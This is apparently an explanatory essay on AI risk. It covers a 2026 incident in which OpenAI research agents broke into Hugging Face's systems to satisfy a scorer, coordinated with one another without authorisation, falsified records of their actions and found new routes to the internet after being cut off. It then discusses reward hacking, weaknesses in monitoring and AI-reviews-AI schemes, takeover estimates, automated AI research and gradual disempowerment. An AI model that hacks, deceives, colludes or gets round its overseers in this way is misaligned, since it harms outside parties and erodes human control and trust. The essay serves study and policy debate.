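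The agents showed less sign of self-preservation. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to take part. This doesn't contradict the theory, in which an agent protects itself only so that it can do more for its goal, and is expendable if others will carry on with that goal. But anyone relying on self-preservation as the warning sign of a dangerous AI could have watched these agents for days and seen nothing wrong.

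The robot in the off-switch game waits for a human when it is unsure whether people want something. Some of the July agents were similarly unsure, but they turned to each other rather than to a human. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Unlike the robot, these agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and a human's opinion of the attack would not have helped them do that.

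OpenAI's own analysis suggests that training partly caused the behaviour. The company trains such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Sometimes an attempt succeeds by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI thinks it started because the company had trained agents to cooperate on other tasks. As with Ofria's digital organisms, this could happen without anyone intending it. However, a rising rate during training does not prove what caused the behaviour. A stronger test would be to remove the faulty rewards, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour went away.

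### Were these just badly configured tests?

A much milder reading, which has considerable support, is that OpenAI set up a dangerous test badly, caught the problem and fixed it. The agents' assignment was to hack something. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would likely have stopped many of the agents' actions. The agents also had hopeless tasks and no good way to give up, which seems like something engineers can fix. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

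Carreira's remark fits the finding that the agents wanted to pass a test, but I doubt that it should reassure anyone much.

 An agent that breaks into another company's servers out of malice at least needs the malice. One that does it to pass a test could find a motive in almost any difficult assignment. (When Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of "no malicious intent", he meant on the part of OpenAI, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear.)

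The configuration of one test also can't explain every incident. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, during training, eight weeks before the ExploitGym runs in July. Anthropic has had similar trouble to OpenAI. It disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies during security tests. One explanation is that Claude mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, calls this an excuse. Even if the explanation is true, a model that makes this mistake in a test might also make it outside one. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

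Hugging Face caught the problem first. It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and 68 days after the first message. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

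The repairs at Hugging Face seem to have gone well. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI's first repair went worse. After agents overloaded the internal server in early July, the security team rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and accidentally wiped the message board. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt server was ready, agents regained internet access and set up a new board. The team had closed particular routes, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

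The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made roughly this complaint at the time, in *AI #178*. He accused OpenAI of presenting the incident as a problem of infrastructure and supervision, and said the deeper problem was that its models would complete a task by means they knew people did not want. By late August, OpenAI had moved closer to his view. It called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its largest training runs, and promised more alignment training as well as better isolation.

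For the argument about repair, this counts as a failure that people survived, noticed, and learned a lot from. The weak point is the eleven-day delay between the new message board and the alarm, because a more capable group of agents could do far more in that time.

### Which safety methods have worked?

The clearest success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which predates these incidents. People judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano helped to introduce the method as a researcher at OpenAI, and it made today's chatbots possible. Hinton has said that it gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, so in this case alignment research also served commercial interests. Christiano does not expect RLHF to be enough. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he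 calls it "extremely difficult to scale" and thinks it will probably break down at some point. He also expects large parts of AI development to become very hard for people to follow, which is a problem for any method that depends on people judging the work.

Another method, reading the agents' written reasoning, worked better in July than one might have expected. Investigators could use it to work out why the agents acted as they did. Even agents that went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the contents of their reasoning, so the models may never have learned to account for a scorer reading it. If that is right, this deliberate restraint in training helped the investigators.

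This success is fragile. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors before running them on its past training runs, so their many detections are weak evidence of what they would catch next time. If a company punishes models for what monitors find in their reasoning, the models may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning instead of behaving better. According to Antena 3, Christiano thinks nobody has yet shown that monitoring reasoning, or using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, works for advanced systems.

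The investigation was also a trial of using AI to oversee AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They could not have finished in the time available without this help. But the AI analysts missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analyst described an agent's deceptive contribution to a private Hugging Face project without making the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern.

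GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. Spot checks can partly make up for this when a system is not much more capable than its human overseers, but with a far more capable system, people would have to rely on its honesty when they were least able to check it.

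Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters could not distinguish responding to a break-in from committing one, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. METR's investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI lifted them.

It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's new measures will work, and so far the company is the main source of evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text, although the investigators took no payment and found no important omission beyond those they noted. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigators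 should examine such questions, including whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes. In a statement when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, Christiano similarly asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

### Christiano's estimate of the risk

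In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He opened by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

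Christiano argues that because developers train models by rewarding high scores, the models come to pursue them, and cheating is often the easiest way to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim at taking over completely. More capable agents might work out that the people who could correct their scores are the main threat to those scores. In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he asks what the same kind of failure would mean with the AI systems of 2028.

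Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. The numbers are easy to confuse because they refer to different events under different conditions. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The 20% figure comes from Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026). The other one-year figures come from a podcast interview that thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes at length.

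| When he said it | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None reported | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | Not fixed | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| November | AI takeover | Three years | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high", no number |
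| November | Loss of control | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Loss of control | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Well above 10% |
| November | Misalignment stops people from living normally, including through side effects | One year | None | Perhaps 20% |

The 50% estimate that made the headlines is therefore for a world that does little about safety, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. That makes him a fairly clear example of the conditional view. His figures are also reasonably consistent. In the podcast he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Multiplying that by 50% gives about 17%, which fits "well above 10%".

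His one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled between September and November, though he worded the event differently. The July incident can't explain this, because he already knew about it in September. He attributes his recent change of mind to AI's progress in mathematics and computer science, and to evidence from METR and Anthropic that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed. So someone could accept everything he says about cheating and still give a far lower estimate if they expected slower progress.

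Mowshowitz largely agrees with Christiano but sees another weak point in the argument. Christiano thinks that agents which had compromised one company might spread across the internet, absorb other companies, recruit human allies and keep expanding. Mowshowitz suspects that many people will not believe this step, and he lists ways things could end better. The agents might stop once they got their reward, they might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. According to Antena 3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term.

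The July incident supports the first part of Christiano's argument, that current training can produce agents that knowingly break rules in pursuit of a score. More capability will not remove that tendency by itself, and it will make the cheating harder to spot. The incident does not directly support the snowball, and Christiano describes the harm from such incidents so far as "very small-scale". The attack faded on 12 July after a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Nobody has explained why the runs ended, but the agents had no means of carrying on without OpenAI's machines. A system that could copy itself elsewhere and pay for its own computing would not have this weakness.

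If the trouble in July was mostly a configuration problem, then better isolation and a way for models to give up on hopeless tasks should reduce such behaviour and keep it rare as models improve. If Christiano is right, it will become less common in the situations that developers train and test for, but reappear in unfamiliar ones. Outside researchers could test which explanation is right by giving new models tasks unlike any that the developer had used, with hidden opportunities to cheat, and publishing how often the models take them.

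## Are people still in control of building AI?

Under the conditional view, people need to direct AI development while it happens, which becomes harder as AI takes over more of the work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have a model that can build its successor alone, and people at both companies still choose what to research. But Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI, and human review has become a bottleneck there.

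### How AI could speed up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. AI can speed up its own development long before that. If a model writes code and runs experiments for its developers, they finish the next model sooner, and the next model helps them more. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build another.

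A loop in which AI helps to improve AI doesn't have to accelerate, because each generation may be harder to build than the one before. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and every new model doubles the speed of research. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. Any number of generations would then fit into four years, which is absurd, so something missing from the example would have to slow the process down. If each generation instead needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is still helping.

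In a September 2026 paper, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others argue that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Hinton and the others also accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the loop.

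### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Claude was at least a collaborator in about 90% of the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) explains that a collaborator does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

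Doing a quarter of the work does not necessarily mean making a quarter of the decisions that shape a model. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", its name for a system that works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. About 70% of OpenAI's researchers use four or more agents, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

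Claude is strongest when someone else has already defined the problem. Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes Claude as much weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving, a skill Anthropic calls research taste. For now, this weakness is a major reason people are still in charge.

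### Has progress become faster?

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

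That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

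METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

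Even if the staff were right about themselves, the company as a whole could still be only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the total speed-up only to about 2.2. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. To go much faster, a company must also speed up the remaining 45%, much of which may be people thinking and checking.

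### Would anyone notice in time?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of its pace of progress, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

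In August, Anthropic told the public that it had not reached a factor of 2. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it "plausible" that the overall factor was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

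On 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

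A company with all the data needed months to work out how fast its research was going, which matters more for human control than whether the factor in July was 1.97 or 2. Benchmarks show that research has sped up only after someone has done the research and used it to train a model. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after the fact. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people at Anthropic can still choose goals and intervene, but the sensing part of their control loop is delayed.

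Outsiders know even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

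The pace could rise further. METR saw no sign that data, computing power or a lack of new ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though its view of these bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident in the result. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a short series of one company's ratings of itself, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. But forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the July incident, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

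### When checking becomes the slow step

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Suppose a company produces 1,000 pieces of research work a month, exactly as many as its reviewers can check. If AI then doubles the output five times, to 32,000 pieces, and review capacity stays the same, the reviewers can check only about 3% of the work.

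| Doublings of output | Pieces of work per month | Share reviewed if capacity stays fixed | Share reviewed if capacity grows by half with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 6.3% | 32% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3.1% | 24% |

Suppose that one piece in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the reviewers, whose capacity stays fixed, choose work at random and catch every flaw in what they review. They will find about one flaw a month however much the company produces. At the start that is every flaw, but after output has doubled five times they will miss 31 out of 32. The company could use only reviewed work, but it would then be back to 1,000 pieces a month and gain nothing from the faster research, so it will be tempted to review less.

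Companies use automated monitors, rather than random selection, to choose what people review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Business Today reports that a monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions, though a single case can contain many decisions.

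This may be a sensible use of people's time, since most of the decisions were presumably harmless. But the 50 cases include only what the monitors caught. To estimate what the monitors miss, a company would have to plant violations among the agents' work and count how many reach a human reviewer.

Anthropic also has Claude review all proposed code changes. The company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them, which is impressive because very good engineers had missed them. But those bugs were accidental. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises the possibility that a misaligned model could deliberately try to corrupt its successor, and a reviewer built on the same model might not report it.

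People may also lose the ability to take over the work again. Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors warn that as researchers withdraw from the process, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them. A company could have its staff keep doing some of the research by hand, as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot, but this would slow its work.

### Should AI do the safety research too?

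If AI speeds up only the research that makes models more capable, safety research falls behind. Suppose a safety problem would take people four years to solve and the models that need the solution are six years away, which leaves two years to spare. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research alone, the models arrive after three years, one year before the solution. If it doubles the pace of safety research too, the solution is ready after two years, a year before the models. On this view, anyone who can't slow the rest of the field down would be reckless to refuse to use AI for safety research.

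Companies already use AI this way to some extent. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Of the part used by AI itself to do such work, about 12% went to safety. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends mostly on people. Even so, most of the new speed seems to be going to work other than safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the US Senate in September that capabilities are outpacing alignment (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*).

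*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating a process that people have designed, such as running a large set of safety tests, and automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. When it was published, the post argued that many such processes were ready to automate, but it was much more skeptical that AI could do the research. Since then, Anthropic has reported a study in which AI agents devised training methods that reduced common alignment failures and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

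It is hard to know whether such research has succeeded. Engineers can time a model to check whether an AI's proposal made it faster, but a test of honesty may give the same score to a model that has become honest and one that has learned to hide its lies. An AI researcher that mainly pursues a good score, as the July agents did, has a strong incentive to produce methods that look successful. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* argues that even AI researchers of roughly human ability, with no hidden aims, might fail to work out how to align a superintelligence. Handing the research over to AI could seem to go well at first and make people complacent, and people are already poor at catching errors in what models produce.

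The dispute is largely about how much easier it is to check safety research than to do it. For some of this work, checking is clearly easier. If an AI finds an input that makes a model misbehave, anyone can run the input and see. But if an AI argues that a new model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, checking the argument may take as much understanding as producing it. The safest division of labour would give AI the work that people can check easily and save people's limited time for the rest. But the rest probably includes the most important questions about superintelligence.

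### How far should people hand over the research?

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI handoff" as the process of handing over significant decision-making power from people to AI systems. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Researchers might let AI do one more kind of task each month because the last one went well, until they are approving summaries of work they no longer understand. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that Apollo has since called on governments to find out how much of the AI development loop companies have automated. Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors want companies to report, among other things, how much they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

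Some prominent safety researchers deny that the plan is a full handoff to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects the claim that there is a "silent consensus" in favour of handing control to AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. He proposes using AI to monitor AI, and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. He doesn't think the field is on course for this.

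Barak's proposal accounts for the speed of AI, since people alone could not monitor billions of decisions. But someone would have to identify the aligned systems early enough to give them the lead. Mowshowitz adds that the proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan beyond improving today's methods and hoping that works.

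In early November, Anthropic said it did not think Claude could safely develop one frontier model after another on its own, with no "meaningful human supervision or understanding". The wording comes from a later restatement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Mowshowitz quotes. On Anthropic's own scale, this counts against letting Claude build a series of models at AL5. The implications for AL4, where people still supervise, are less clear. Claude could lead all of the research while a few people read its reports, and whether that supervision was "meaningful" would depend on how much they could find out for themselves.

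On 30 November, Amodei announced a more concrete measure. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Two weeks would add about 4% to a round of development that took a year but 50% to one that took four weeks, so the rule would matter most if models began improving their successors faster and faster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The distinction is hard to make even in good faith, because research such as RLHF can make models both safer and more capable.

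## Could people lose influence even if AI systems do what they are told?

Even if companies solve the problems described so far and every AI system does what its operator asks, people could lose influence slowly because firms, governments and audiences come to need them less. They could also lose it suddenly if a small group uses obedient AI to take power.

### Why institutions have mostly served people

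*Gradual Disempowerment* starts with the question of why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. They do so imperfectly and often unjustly, but someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, thanks to farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly care about their own pay.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately push them to, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need living believers to pass them on. An institution that badly harmed the people it relied on would weaken itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

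For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI does nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply, there may be no other tasks for them to move to. Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows tenfold. Total pay stays the same, but workers receive a tenth of their former share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but direct less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

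Something similar could happen in culture. Creeds that ruined their believers have usually died out with their communities, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of the world's content, an idea could spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

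States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less reason to do either. Its citizens might still vote, but elections will decide less if ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

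### What oil states can and can't show

The closest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or a similar source and hardly taxes its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have little leverage from threatening to withhold it. The comparison shows that people can be well off and still lack influence. Qatar's citizens are among the richest people in the world, yet they can't vote out their ruler.

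But Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Many autocratic oil states were autocratic before they had oil, and political scientists still argue about how much oil contributed to autocracy. Strong institutions might therefore survive large AI revenues if they are in place before the money arrives.

The comparison could also understate the problem. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and engineers, many of them from abroad, who can refuse to work, while an AI-run state might need almost nobody. Oil states offer some evidence that a government's dependence on its people matters, but no country has yet shown what happens when that dependence disappears completely.

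### How a loss in one place weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state tries to repair harms caused by the market, the repairs tend to move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would leave the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

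People could lose influence without anyone plotting it or any AI system disobeying. Managers replace staff with AI to save money, and ministers consult it because its advice is good. A country that holds back alone gives up growth. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 4% a year because it keeps people in charge while the other grows at 10% because it delegates to AI, the second will be about three times as large after 20 years. The leaders of the first country could understand that delegating reduces people's influence and still decide to do it to keep up.

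Kulveit and colleagues discuss several remedies, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that bargain on behalf of individuals, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence. They don't estimate how likely the scenario is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and few of the steps towards that outcome have happened yet.

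### Disempowerment in conversations with an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a smaller kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

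A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on four levels, from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot. For actions, the rating was severe if a user handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

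| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user really had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user really had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but for an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, the first row would mean about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them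 and immediately regretted it.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings.

The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

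Even perfect measurements of this kind wouldn't show whether society as a whole is losing influence. Under the study's definition, a person is empowered if she sees the world accurately, judges for herself and acts on her values, even if nothing she does affects her employer or her government. Software conversations scored among the lowest for disempowerment, yet Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of replacement.

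Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI assistants will compete with people who don't. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want. The study did not examine any team's work, so this remains a hypothesis. The measures proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* would provide more direct evidence. They include the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

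### Is the gradual scenario plausible?

The economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but is very far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. His main objection is about collusion. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that coordinates against him, but this hardly ever happens because everyone else is too busy competing. He doubts that AIs in China and America would collude much either, and he expects AI to stay fairly decentralised, with many human owners.

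Cowen's objection is a good reason to doubt a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but people could lose influence without one. Horses lost their jobs because one farmer after another found a tractor cheaper. The argument assumes only that institutions had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative in order to function, not that anyone ever steered history. Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer, because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote.

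People who own shares in AI companies could live on the returns after their wages disappear, but they could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because land was no longer the most important kind of capital. If a family's savings grow by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%, after 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has shrunk by 93%.

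A fund that held shares in every company would avoid this, as long as new companies sold shares to the public and the family reinvested its returns. That could protect many people, though not the large number who own no shares. Even shareholders would be protected only as long as courts and police honoured their claims.

Aligned AI might itself be the remedy. An honest assistant could warn people that they were losing influence, which makes it much less likely that they would lose it without noticing, and could help them organise. One commenter under Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, so today's institutional troubles may look trivial to a civilisation with superhuman help. But a manager whose assistant warns her about delegating too much will still lose customers if she holds back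 and her competitors don't.

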